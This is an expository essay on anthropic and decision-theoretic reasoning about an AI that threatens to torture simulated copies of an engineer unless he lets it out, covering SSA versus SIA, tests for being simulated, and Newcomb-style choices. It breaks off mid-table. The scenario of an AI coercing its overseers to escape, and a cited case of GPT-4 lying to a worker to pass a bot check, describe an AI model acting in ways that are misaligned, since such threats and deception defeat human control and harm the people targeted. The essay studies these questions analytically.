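The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells him to reason as if he were a random member of the observers who exist in his reference class. Suppose he takes this class to be everyone who is having exactly his present experience. Every member has this experience whether there are a million and one of them or only one, so having it tells him nothing about whether the copies exist. His credence that they exist stays at *p*. If they do, *N* of the *N* + 1 people in his position are copies, so his credence that he is a copy is

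*pN* / (*N* + 1).

The self-indication assumption (SIA) tells him to give a hypothesis more weight in proportion to how many observers in his situation it contains. The hypothesis that the copies exist contains *N* + 1 such people, so its weight is *p*(*N* + 1). The hypothesis that they don't exist contains one, so its weight is 1 − *p*. The two weights add up to *pN* + 1, of which the copies account for *pN*. His credence that he is a copy is therefore

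*pN* / (*pN* + 1).

Suppose he thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the AI has made a million copies. SSA gives a probability of 0.001 × 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 0.1%, that he is a copy. SIA gives 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

The rules differ on whether being in his position is evidence that many people are in it. Under SIA it is, because he is more likely to be in this position if more people are. Under SSA with this narrow reference class it isn't, because somebody would have been reading the message in any case.

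Both formulas satisfy Elga's principle, which applies only within a single world, so it can't be used to choose between them. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) explains the same limitation with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her on Tuesday. The three possible awakenings feel the same, but Elga's principle requires equal probabilities only for the two tails awakenings, because the heads awakening belongs to a different world.

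Elga thinks each awakening should get a credence of one third, but he needs another argument to show it. The researchers could wait until after Monday's awakening to toss the coin, so if Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should give heads one half, as she would for any fair coin not yet tossed. Monday with heads is therefore as likely as Monday with tails. The indifference principle makes Monday with tails as likely as Tuesday with tails, so each of the three gets one third. This result agrees with SIA. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* reaches one third in a different way and counts the agreement in favour of Elga's reasoning.

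The same argument creates a difficulty for SSA in the engineer's case. Suppose the AI says that it will make its million copies tomorrow and have each of them relive today's conversation. The engineer then learns that he is the original. Under SIA, his credence that the AI will make the copies returns to his original one in a thousand. Under SSA with the narrow reference class, it falls to about one in a billion. He would be almost certain that the AI would fail to make the copies, although he had learned nothing about its computer or its plans.

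SIA has its own problem, called the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers in the universe as the other. A philosopher who follows SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) criticizes SIA for favouring highly populated universes in this way.

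Adlam's view allows a third answer. The engineer could keep his credence that the copies existed at 0.1% both before and after learning that he was the original. Before learning this, he could divide that 0.1% however he liked between being the original and being a copy, so his credence that he was a copy could be anything from zero to 0.1%.

### The choice of reference class

SSA gives a low figure here because the reference class is so narrow. Suppose the engineer instead thinks of himself as a random person in a world with eight billion people besides the engineer and any copies of him. About one person in eight billion is reading the AI's message if there are no copies, compared with about a million in eight billion if there are a million copies. Finding himself among those readers is then strong evidence that the copies exist, and SSA gives almost the same answer as SIA, about 99.9%.

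Brewer and colleagues illustrate this kind of evidence with Alice, who has spent her life in a cell and has no idea how many people live in Wales or the United States. Knowing that she was born in Wales should raise her credence from one half to three quarters that Wales has the larger population. Wales in fact has the smaller population, but she hasn't been told the facts that would show this. They propose multiplying the probability that someone with all your characteristics exists by the probability of selecting that person from everyone in the reference class. They argue that the choice of class doesn't affect the important conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question.

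For the engineer, a class of eight billion is large enough, but a class containing only people with his exact experience is not. A defender of the 0.1% would dispute, however, that he should think of himself as a random person rather than a random reader of this message. A large reference class also limits the effect of copying. Once copies make up nearly everyone in the class, adding more hardly changes anyone's chance of being in the engineer's position. With eight billion other people, no number of copies can multiply his odds that the copies exist by more than about eight billion, whereas SIA sets no such limit.

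### Bigger boasts

Under SIA, the engineer's odds of being a copy are *pN* to 1. If the AI claims ten times as many copies and he finds the claim half as believable, his odds become five times as high. The AI can therefore partly make up for an implausible claim by claiming more copies.

| Claimed copies | Credence in the claim | Credence in being a copy, SSA with the narrow class | Credence in being a copy, SIA |
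|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 1% | about 91% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | about 0.1% | about 99.9% |
| 1 trillion | 0.0001% | about 0.0001% | about 99.9999% |

Exaggerating the number of copies does not help the AI if the engineer's credence in the claim falls at least as fast as the number rises. It is reasonable for his credence to fall that fast when the number is far beyond what the AI's computer could run. But to keep his credence in being a copy below 50%, he would have to give the claim of a million copies a probability of less than one in a million. Few people can justify a probability that small about a machine they do not fully understand.

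The engineer should also consider when the AI would make such a claim. Enßlin and Westerkamp argue that people who refuse to switch doors may be reasoning sensibly about a real game show, where the host doesn't have to follow the textbook rules. A host might offer a switch only to contestants who had already chosen the right door. Similarly, if the AI would claim to have made a million copies whether or not it had made any, the claim is no evidence that they exist. The engineer's credence should then depend on what he knows about the AI's abilities and motives. Under SIA, he may still have a high credence that he is a copy, since SIA gives a lot of weight to even a very small probability of a million copies.

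Only copies having his experience count towards *N*. If the AI has copied a million other people, he has more reason to believe it can copy him, but none of those copies could be him.

### Copies that differ in small details

In 2006, the statistician Radford Neal proposed a method that needs no reference class. As Brewer and colleagues describe it, you use everything you know, including all your memories, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories exists".

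If the engineer's copies are exact, this evidence doesn't change his credence that they exist. It stays at 0.1%, because someone would have his memories whether or not there were copies.

The answer changes if the copies differ slightly. Suppose everyone in his position, including the original, sees a random flicker on the screen, and any particular flicker is extremely unlikely. Each copy is one more chance for somebody to see exactly the flicker he saw. With a million copies and the original, there are a million and one chances instead of one, which raises his credence that he is a copy to about 99.9%, the same as under SIA.

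In an intermediate case, there are only a thousand equally likely flickers. At least one of the million copies is then practically certain to see the same flicker he does, while without the copies the chance that anyone sees it is one in a thousand. His evidence therefore favours the copies by a factor of a thousand rather than a million, and his credence that he is a copy is about 50%.

It is odd that a flicker with no bearing on the threat could matter so much, and that a threatener might do better by copying people imperfectly. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik describes another problem with Neal's method. If the multiverse is so large that someone with your memories is bound to exist somewhere, you can't learn anything from the fact that such a person exists.

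Elga's principle has trouble with small differences too. Weatherson imagines a thousand duplicates of a woman called Dakota in a circle of coloured cells. The colours change so gradually from green through blue, red and yellow that nobody could tell two neighbouring cells apart. Under Elga's principle, each Dakota should therefore think she is equally likely to be in her own cell or the next one. Repeated around the circle, this reasoning would require the Dakota in the green cell to think she was just as likely to be in the red one, although she can see that her walls are green. Weatherson doesn't consider this fatal, because Elga could count two predicaments as similar only if they are indistinguishable from all the same predicaments.

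### Bostrom's simulation argument

The best-known probability argument about simulations concerns whole civilizations. Bostrom (2003) argued that at least one of the following is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level reach the stage at which they could run many detailed simulations of their ancestors.
2. Almost none of the civilizations that reach this stage run a significant number of such simulations.
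3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

The argument depends on the fraction of people who are simulated. Let *n* be the average number of ancestor simulations per civilization, counting civilizations that never run any. If each simulation contains about as many people as have lived in a real civilization before it can run simulations, the fraction is *n*/(*n* + 1). Suppose that one civilization in a thousand becomes able to run simulations and runs a million of them. Then *n* is 1,000 and about 99.9% of people are simulated. Bostrom says that anyone who accepts such a fraction should think they are probably simulated. He concludes only that one of the three alternatives holds, so someone who is confident that we are not simulated should accept the first or the second.

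The engineer got the same 99.9% from SIA, but his one in a thousand was a credence about a single AI. In Bostrom's argument, one in a thousand is the proportion of civilizations that actually reach this stage. Simulated people therefore outnumber the others within a single world, so SSA gives the same answer.

The same thing could happen with threats. Suppose many AIs send the same kind of message to many engineers, and one AI in a thousand has made a million copies of the person it is threatening. Then about 99.9% of the people reading such messages are copies. An engineer who knew this, and had no other evidence about which kind of AI he was facing, should conclude under either SSA or SIA that he was probably a copy. The choice between the two rules matters most for the first AI to make such a threat.

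Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, gives a new argument that we are much more likely to be in a simulation than not, but rejects the common idea that finding many simulations running, or running them ourselves, must raise our odds of being simulated. For example, simulators might usually shut down any simulation whose inhabitants start running computationally demanding simulations of their own. In that case, still being here after we had run many would be evidence that nobody was simulating us.

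A standard objection to Bostrom's argument is that it undermines its own evidence. Our estimates of what an advanced civilization could simulate come from what we have observed about brains and computers. If we are in a simulation, we have observed only the simulated world, and the simulators' world might have different physics or no human beings. The argument relies on our observations to show that simulations are common, but its conclusion is that we probably made those observations inside one. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this selective scepticism in a 2013 paper. Azhar and colleagues describe that paper as a refutation of Bostrom.

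A defender could reply that the conclusion follows either way. If we are in a simulation, the conclusion is true. If we are not, our evidence is reliable and shows that simulated people probably outnumber the rest, so we are probably simulated. But the second case assumes that we are not in a simulation, so it can't show that we are. Bostrom's argument can still show that some beliefs conflict, such as believing both that nearly everyone like us is simulated and that we are not. It is less useful for learning what the simulators' world is like.

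The objection is weaker against a threat from an AI that the engineer already knows to exist, because he doesn't have to infer unknown simulators from the general nature of the universe. If he is the original, he learned about the AI's computer from the world in which it is running. An exact copy would have the same beliefs about that computer, which is the one simulating him, so the copy's beliefs about it are as reliable as the original's.

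This evidence can also reassure him. If the original knows that the computer is far too small to emulate a person, it isn't running any copies of him. The engineer can share that confidence unless the AI may have changed what the copies see, in which case he could be a copy who sees a small computer while a much larger one runs him. This resembles the ordinary brain-in-a-vat story, which Elga would let him all but dismiss. The objection applies in full again if the AI may have invented him from scratch, because his beliefs about computers might then have nothing to do with the computer running him.

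## Whether a person inside a simulated test could find out

The engineer can't be certain that he is outside the simulation, because a good enough copy would see everything he sees. But people know many things without being certain of them, such as what they had for breakfast, even though those memories are occasionally wrong. The engineer might know in this ordinary way that he is the original. If he doesn't, there may be something he can check.

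### Knowledge without certainty

Fallibilism is the view that you can know something even if your evidence leaves a small chance that you are wrong. It helps the engineer only if his chance of being a copy is small. If he thinks the AI's claim of a million copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true, then under SSA with the narrow reference class, his chance of being a copy is about 0.1%. A fallibilist could allow that he knows he is the original, though not every fallibilist would, since someone holding one of a thousand lottery tickets doesn't seem to know that it will lose. If he reasons by SIA, he is almost certainly a copy, and he couldn't know otherwise by any sensible standard. Schneider (2024) makes a similar point about simulated universes in *Illusory world skepticism*. Fallibilism answers a sceptic who argues that we might be deceived, but not one who argues that we probably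 are.

A second reply to scepticism starts from an example by the philosopher Fred Dretske. A visitor to a zoo sees some zebras. He couldn't tell them from mules painted to look like zebras, but he still seems to know that they are zebras, because ordinary zoos don't paint mules. On this view, to know something you have to rule out only the relevant alternatives, those that are serious possibilities where you are. An example by Alvin Goldman shows how surroundings can matter. A man drives through a district where, unknown to him, nearly all the barns are only fronts. He happens to look at a real barn, but he doesn't seem to know that it is one.

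As long as no computer can emulate a person, a simulated test is like the painted mules. Once an AI exists that could copy the engineer and has some reason to, he is more like the driver. This is true even if the AI never threatens him or mentions copies, just as nobody has told the driver about the fake barns. A threat from an AI that can't emulate people doesn't change his situation. David Lewis held that just paying attention to a possibility makes it relevant. If so, any chatbot could mention copies and the engineer would stop knowing that he is real until he forgot the message. But the message wouldn't make the torture any more likely, so it would give him no better reason to obey.

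Externalists hold that knowledge depends on how your belief is connected to the facts, whether or not you can check that connection yourself. In a simple version, you know something if it is true and you came to believe it in a way that usually gives the right answer in your circumstances. If the AI is bluffing, the engineer gets the right answer by trusting his memories, and he knows that he is the original. If it has made a million copies, trusting the same memories gives the wrong answer for a million people out of a million and one, so even the original doesn't know. The engineer can't use this account, because to find out whether he knows, he would first have to find out whether the AI is bluffing.

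Even if he counts as knowing that he is the original, that wouldn't settle what he should do. The inequality for his choice contains his credence that he is a copy, so he still has to multiply the remaining 0.1% by how bad the torture would be.

### When the doubt becomes serious

Elga allows a default bias against ordinary sceptical hypotheses, such as being a lone brain in a vat, but not against self-locating ones. The engineer's doubt starts as something like the ordinary kind and becomes self-locating once he believes the copies exist. The more he learns about what the AI can do, the less he is entitled to dismiss that doubt.

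In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) draw a related contrast between people and AI agents. An AI agent might know that other agents simulate it, have a fairly complete picture of the world, and be unsure only whether it is in one of those simulations. People who learned that they were in a simulation would have to revise their whole view of the world, and would still wonder who was running it and why. That is true of a simulated universe, but in a simulated test the engineer is closer to the AI agent, because he already has a good idea of who would be running the simulation, on what computer and why.

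### Whether the things in the test are real

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers answers scepticism differently. He agrees that we can't know we aren't in a simulation, but denies that being in one would make the things around us unreal. In the film *The Matrix*, a child who seems to bend a spoon says that there is no spoon. Chalmers thinks the child should have said that there is a spoon, a digital one. On this view, objects made of bits are as real as objects made of particles, and people who have always lived among digital spoons are right to believe that spoons exist.

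Schneider accepts that simulated worlds are real in this sense, but replies that a real world can still deceive the people in it. Schneider imagines Pandora, a superintelligent AI that builds a simulated world with invented laws of nature, a fake history and a made-up religion. The bits exist, but the inhabitants' beliefs about their past are false. Pandora's simulation differs from a climate model, whose designers try to be accurate.

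Schneider considers a deceptive simulation a serious possibility for anyone who already accepts that we are probably simulated, though its probability might not reach 10%. Schneider reasons that the most advanced civilizations are probably superintelligent AIs, and that AI systems already deceive people. In one safety test, GPT-4 told a worker it had hired online that it was a human with a visual impairment, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. This is weak evidence about unknown simulators who may be billions of years ahead of us. The engineer can expect deception without it, because a copy in a test that feels real is necessarily deceived about where he is.

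Even if Chalmers is right, few of the beliefs that matter to a copy would be true. "There is a screen in front of me" might be true, if a digital screen counts, but "I drove to work this morning" and "if I type the password, the AI will get out" are false. A digital screen may not count, because the copy's idea of a screen comes from the original's life among physical ones. A lifelong inhabitant of a simulation could say he had always meant digital screens by the word, but the copy can't. The copy also wouldn't be comforted to learn that simulated things are real, because that would include any torture.

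### Whether having experiences proves that you are not simulated

The engineer might argue that he is having experiences, that nothing inside a computer can have experiences, and that he is therefore not a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues discuss this as the objection that perfect simulations are impossible in principle. The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on whether the claim about computers is true.

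Functionalists reject that claim. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, so an emulation that reproduced the workings of the engineer's brain would have his experiences too. Every copy could then go through the same argument and reach a false conclusion. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room is a well-known argument against functionalism. A man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following a rule book. He doesn't understand a word, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

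Even if Searle's side is right and an emulation would feel nothing, it would still claim to be conscious. When the engineer says he is having experiences, events in his brain produce the words, and the emulation reproduces the pattern of those events. If asked to prove it was real, it would give the argument from consciousness as confidently as he would. (If consciousness has effects in the brain that a computer can't reproduce, the emulation might say something else, but then it would have failed as an emulation.) A listener couldn't tell from these claims which of them was conscious.

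The engineer is in a better position. If emulations feel nothing, he is right to conclude that he isn't one, and there is nobody inside the computer to torture. But he can be only as confident of this as he is that emulations feel nothing. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that emulations are conscious and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI is running a million of them. That doubt about consciousness lowers his credence that he is a copy from about 0.1% to 0.01% under SSA with the narrow reference class, but only from 99.9% to 99% under SIA. To get below 50% under SIA, he would have to be more than 99.9% sure that no emulation is conscious, and few people who have read both sides of this dispute could be that sure.

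The argument does not work against a biological duplicate. If the Philosophy Defense Force grew Dup a body and a brain, Dup is conscious by anyone's standards but is not Dr. Evil.

Kovarik and colleagues don't add to the debate about human experience, but they can't see how the objection could hold for AI agents. An AI runs on a computer whether its surroundings are real or simulated. It learns about those surroundings through a stream of bits, and a simulator could in principle supply the same stream.

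### What a check can achieve

A check is useful to the extent that it would turn out differently for a copy. Suppose the engineer is sure that copies exist, and thinks a check has a 99% chance of exposing the simulation to anyone inside it. If he tries it and finds nothing wrong, his odds of being a copy fall to a hundredth of what they were. If there is only one copy, his credence that he is the copy drops from 50% to about 1%. If there are a million, the odds start at a million to one in favor of his being a copy and fall to ten thousand to one, so he should still believe that he is one.

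The 99% is the engineer's own estimate. The AI doesn't have to defeat the check to keep him in doubt, as long as he thinks it could.

Finding out that you are in a test is easier than finding out that you are not. Bostrom (2025) points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that simulators could make a window pop up telling you that you live in a computer simulation, with a link for more information. A window telling the engineer that he is not in a simulation could not prove it, because the AI could show the same window to his simulated copies.

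### Looking for physical traces

The best-known physical test comes from *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012). Physicists already simulate the strong nuclear force in regions a few femtometres across, about the size of an atomic nucleus, by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. Beane and colleagues asked what we would notice if someone had simulated our universe on a cubic grid of the same kind.

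The clearest sign would be in cosmic rays, fast particles from space. As *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) explains, protons above roughly 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> electronvolts should lose energy by interacting with the faint radiation that fills the universe, producing a cut-off in the energies we observe. A grid would impose a maximum energy of its own. If that maximum were close to the observed cut-off, the most energetic rays would arrive unevenly from different parts of the sky, in a pattern that reflected the grid's axes. Beane and colleagues concluded from the cut-off that the grid's points can be no more than about 10<sup>−12</sup> femtometres apart. If the points were much closer together than that, there would be hardly any pattern to detect.

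They assumed that the simulators used the method that needs the least computing, without the corrections that physicists now make routinely, and they conceded that better methods would hide most of the traces. They still hope that simulators with finite resources can't make the grid spacing zero. Bostrom doubts that superintelligent simulators would use a uniform grid, since generating convincing impressions for the people inside would take far less computing.

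The test wouldn't help the engineer learn whether he is a copy. He has no cosmic-ray observatory in the room, and if he is a copy and looks up the results, he will read whatever the AI has put on the page. Even finding a grid wouldn't tell him which of the million and one engineers he was, because it would suggest that the whole universe was a simulation, including the original and the AI.

He could look for faults closer to hand, such as a clock that runs backwards. Bostrom is sceptical of reported glitches, because hallucinations, bad memory and fraud would produce such reports in an unsimulated world too. Simulators could also prevent faults, or edit the brain of anyone who noticed one. Dreamers accept many absurdities, so a small edit may be enough. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) suggests that a person's state of mind may in principle contain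 enough information to show whether it is simulated, but that people lack the computing power to use that information.

If the AI is running the test to predict what the original person will do, altering the copy's beliefs makes the prediction less reliable. The alteration hardly matters if the AI only wants to frighten the original person.

### Demanding a costly computation

The engineer could ask for a result that takes a lot of computation to fake. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2003 paper saying that simulators could leave out most microscopic events and fill them in when somebody looks. The exception is systems that people design to exploit such events and produce results they can verify. A computer is such a system, so the engineer might use one that the AI can't reach to find the prime factors of a very long number. The search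 may take hours, but he can check the answer by multiplying. If he is a copy, plausible-looking digits would fail this check, so something has to carry out the search.

The AI could do the factoring, and it would have to do it only once, because exact copies would all choose the same number. It could pause the copies while it worked, and they wouldn't notice because their clocks would stop too. If the number was too hard to factor, the AI could make the simulated computer crash, which might look suspicious, or end the test. Bostrom expects simulators to do the same with whole civilizations, stepping in when one uses too much computing power or shutting it down. All this takes computing time, but a copy would see no sign of it.

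A quantum computer would make the demand harder to meet. In 2017 the physicists Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that a standard method of simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers becomes impractical for certain systems. Simulating a few hundred electrons could require more memory than all the atoms in the observable universe could supply. Some news outlets reported this as proof that we are not in a simulation. Bostrom replies that simulators might have quantum computers, or might imitate how such a system looks without calculating its physics. Imitation fails if the engineer can verify the answer, so giving the quantum computer a suitable problem might expose an AI that had only ordinary hardware. He would need a powerful quantum computer in the room and good reason to think that the AI didn't have one.

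### Choosing an experiment at random

Kovarik and colleagues also discuss a second objection, which they take more seriously than the one about consciousness: perfect simulations are impossible in practice. They suggest that a capable enough agent might always be able to expose the simulation with a randomly chosen experiment. The engineer, for example, might roll dice to choose a check, because a simulator that knew which check was coming could prepare for it.

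A simulator could create details only when they are needed, as some video games generate the landscape while the player walks into it. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent AI perfecting this technique. The AI would have access to the copy's brain, so it could tell where he was about to look. If he noticed a mistake anyway, it could go back to a saved state and run the scene again.

Simulating the details of the room might take little computation. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* cites an estimate by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that people use only about 10 bits per second of the roughly trillion bits that reach their senses. But the AI would still have to emulate the brain of the man looking at the room.

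A simulated test takes more work to build when the person inside it can do more things. Kovarik and colleagues describe two donors who each give a program to a trusted third party, Cecile. Each program receives a list of numbers and returns the amount to give to charity. Cecile can simulate the programs as often as she likes, and they have no way to distinguish a simulated run from the real one. If the programs had to log in to their owners' bank accounts and send the money, Cecile would have to build replicas of the banks' online systems. The engineer has many more options. He can open a drawer, read page 212 of a manual or telephone his sister. To simulate the call, the AI would have to imitate her well enough to convince someone who has known her all his life, although it could use his own memories of her.

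The dice prove nothing, since simulated dice can also fall at random. By Radford Neal's method, enough rolls would even count as evidence for the copies, just as the flicker on the screen does.

### Waiting for the test to end

The engineer could also do nothing and wait. The Force gave its target ten minutes. If nobody has tortured him some time after that, he can be fairly sure he is Dr. Evil, because the Force keeps its word.

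The engineer's AI is less dependable. Suppose he expects it to stop nine in ten copies at the deadline and keep the rest running. If there was one copy and he is still there after the deadline, his credence that he is the copy should fall from 50% to about 9%. If there were a million copies, a hundred thousand are still running, and he should still think he is one of them. A copy that the AI switches off learns nothing. Waiting also amounts to refusing, so anything he learns comes too late to help him choose.

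The AI could also restart the test by returning a copy to a state saved before the message arrived. He would remember nothing of the first run, just as O'Leary at two o'clock has forgotten waking at one. Each restart takes more computing time but adds another occasion on which someone reads the message. Elga's principle applies to different times as well as different people, so one copy restarted until he has read the message a thousand times counts as much as a thousand copies who each read it once.

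### Claims that nobody could simulate the universe

In 2025, two papers argued that our universe can't be a simulation, one from physics and the other from logic. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) starts from the fact that computers have to obey physics. Under the holographic principle, a region's surface area limits how much information it can contain, and thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit. Vazza combined these limits to estimate the energy needed to store the information in three systems.

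| System | Smallest detail | Information | Minimum energy to store it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10<sup>−33</sup> cm (the Planck length) | 3.5 × 10<sup>124</sup> bits | About 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> times the energy in the visible universe |
| Earth in full detail | 1.6 × 10<sup>−33</sup> cm | 9.8 × 10<sup>74</sup> bits | Roughly the energy from converting a whole star cluster |
| Earth in less detail | 1.2 × 10<sup>−21</sup> cm | 1.65 × 10<sup>51</sup> bits | What the Sun gives off in two minutes |

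Vazza gave the less detailed Earth only enough resolution to reproduce the high-energy neutrinos that pass through the planet. An advanced civilization might manage to store this version, but even with a black hole as the computer, simulating one second would take more than a million years.

These limits do not rule out that the engineer is simulated. Vazza concedes that simulating a single person's brain, with everything else as a detailed hallucination, poses no obvious computing problem. In Vazza's view, the difficulty arises when many people share a world and do physics experiments in it, because the simulators then need a consistent model of the planet down to very small scales. An AI testing one man for ten minutes can avoid most of that difficulty.

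In a commentary summarized in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, Edge and Brown (2026) respond that simulators need to reproduce people's experience, not all the physics behind it. They also argue that Vazza claims without proof that a shared world would need so much detail. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View* (2026) likewise proposes a simulation that depends on its observers and needs far less computation.

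Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, use logic to argue that the universe can't be a simulation. They treat a complete theory of physics as a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving results. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that can express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues take some of these statements to describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They conclude that a simulation would miss such facts because it also follows mechanical rules.

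Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that rules can produce things they can't prove anything about. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. No general method can tell you whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle down, but a computer can still run any pattern step by step. Undecidability would prevent a simulation only if the universe had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next, and nobody has found a physical process that does this. The reply seems right. It also limits what follows from the conjecture in *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) that proving our universe is a simulation is an undecidable problem. Even if that is true, a copy who saw Bostrom's pop-up window could have excellent evidence of being in a simulation without a proof.

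One part of Faizal and colleagues' case would matter even for a short test. They draw on John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians can recognize truths that no computer could prove, and on Penrose's proposal that quantum events in the brain make this possible. If human thought can't be computed, no ordinary computer could emulate the engineer, and the first premise of the argument for giving in would be false. The usual objection is that a mathematician must assume the formal system is consistent to see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true, and a computer given the same assumption can derive the statement too.

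## Decision theory: whether to give in to the threat

### The selfish calculation

What the engineer should do depends on what he could lose as well as on his credence that he is a copy. Let *q* now stand for that credence, *H* for the harm to a copy who refused, and *L* for the loss if the original gave in. Assume for the moment that the AI would certainly carry out its threat. The simple rule for a selfish person is then to give in when

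*qH* > (1 − *q*)*L*.

Suppose the AI's release would be 100 times as bad for him as the torture, so *H* is 1 and *L* is 100. If *q* is 0.999, refusing has an expected harm of 0.999 and giving in has an expected harm of 0.1, so he should give in. If *q* is 0.001, the expected harms are 0.001 and 99.9, so he should refuse. He should give in only if *q* is above about 0.99.

SIA and SSA with the narrow reference class produce roughly these two credences from the same one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI has made a million copies. Two engineers could therefore agree about the AI and about how bad each outcome would be, but disagree about whether to give in because they reason differently about who they are.

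If he is sure that *N* copies exist and thinks he is equally likely to be anyone in his position, his odds of being a copy are *N* to 1. He should then give in when *NH* is greater than *L*, so the AI can outweigh any fixed loss by making enough copies.

### Caring about more than himself

Most people would also care what a freed AI did to everyone else. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that it would kill all eight billion people, and he considers each death as bad as the torture of one copy. *L* is then at least 800 million times *H*. Even if he were certain that a million copies existed, he should refuse.

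Caring about the copies could push the engineer the other way. When the copies are only hostages, as in the first part of Armstrong's puzzle, someone who cares about them has to weigh *NH* against *L* even if he knows he is the original. Once the AI makes each copy's fate depend on that copy's own answer, the engineer's answer can save only himself, so his concern for the others doesn't affect the calculation unless his answer is also evidence of theirs.

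### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists have argued about choices of this kind since 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. In it, you see a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

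*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) summarizes Nozick's two arguments about Newcomb's problem. The argument for taking one box is that if you take both, the predictor has probably foreseen this, and you will get only $1,000. The argument for taking both is that your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more. Evidential decision theory favours taking one box because doing so is evidence that the opaque box contains the larger prize, while causal decision theory favours taking both because it considers only what your choice would cause.

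The computer scientist Scott Aaronson connects Newcomb's problem with simulated people in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). You could base your choice on anything, such as whether an obscure childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. Aaronson argues that to predict such a choice reliably, the predictor would need a simulation of you so detailed that it was another copy of you. You might be that copy as you look at the boxes, and if you are, your choice causes the predictor to put the million in the box or leave it out.

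Radford Neal made the same argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* and works out the sums in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). Suppose you are equally likely to be the real person or the simulation. If you are real, taking one box loses $1,000. If you are the simulation, it gains $1 million for the real person. On average, taking one box is better by

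½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

Causal decision theory therefore also favours taking one box. Under evidential decision theory, the advantage of taking one box is nearly twice as large when the predictor is nearly perfect, because your choice is also evidence that the other "you" makes the same choice.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that the AI researcher Gary Drescher also defends taking one box, but for a different reason. In Drescher's account, you choose something more abstract than a physical act, and this choice affects both the prediction and what you do. In the argument that you might be a simulation, your choice affects only one of them, and you don't know which.

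The simulated person in Newcomb's problem gains nothing by taking one box, because the million goes to someone else and the predictor will presumably switch the simulation off. Neal concedes that a simulated person who didn't care about the real one should choose as if he were real, and then causal decision theory again favours taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who can never be sure that he isn't the real person. The AI's threat works even if a copy doesn't care about the real person, because a copy who refuses will himself suffer.

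An AI that is only fairly good at predicting the engineer gives him much less reason to think he is a copy. Neal shows that a predictor could predict well enough to create Newcomb's problem by using statistical patterns in how people choose, without simulating anyone. In those cases, Neal recommends taking both boxes.

### Why it matters that everyone chooses alike

The engineer's answer may be evidence about what the original and the other copies will do. Suppose there are 999 copies, so *q* is 0.999, and the AI is still certain to carry out its threat.

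A causal decision theorist counts only the effects of his own answer. If he is a copy, giving in releases nothing. He compares 0.999 with 0.1 and gives in. But if all thousand men reason this way, the original gives in too, and the AI gets out.

An evidential decision theorist treats his own answer as evidence of how the original will answer. If he is certain that everyone will answer alike, he can expect the AI to get out once he gives in, whether he is the original or a copy. If he cares about the outside world even as a copy, he compares an expected harm of 0.999 from his own torture with a loss of 100 from the AI's escape, and refuses. With these numbers, he should refuse even if the answers match imperfectly, as long as his giving in makes it at least one percentage point more likely that the original gives in.

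Evidential decision theory sometimes favours giving in. If the person threatened cares about every copy as much as himself, he has to weigh the torture of 999 people against a loss of 100, so he gives in.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, you follow the policy that would have been best before you learned what situation you were in. Alexander illustrates this in *The Hour I First Believed* with a story called counterfactual mugging. God tosses a coin. If it lands tails, He gives you $1 million, but only if He predicts that you would have given Him $5 on heads. It lands heads, and He asks for the $5. Paying gains you nothing now, but an updateless person pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying was worth almost $500,000 on average.

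A completely selfish engineer who chose his policy before the AI copied him would have no reason to give in to threats against copies, because he would know that he was the original and wouldn't care what happened to them. After reading the message, he might regret the policy, because he could now be one of the copies. A copy would remember choosing the policy, even though the policy was never meant to protect him. The engineer would have had a reason to protect the copies only if he had expected that he might wake up as one.

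| What he cares about | Causal | Evidential, if all answer alike | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
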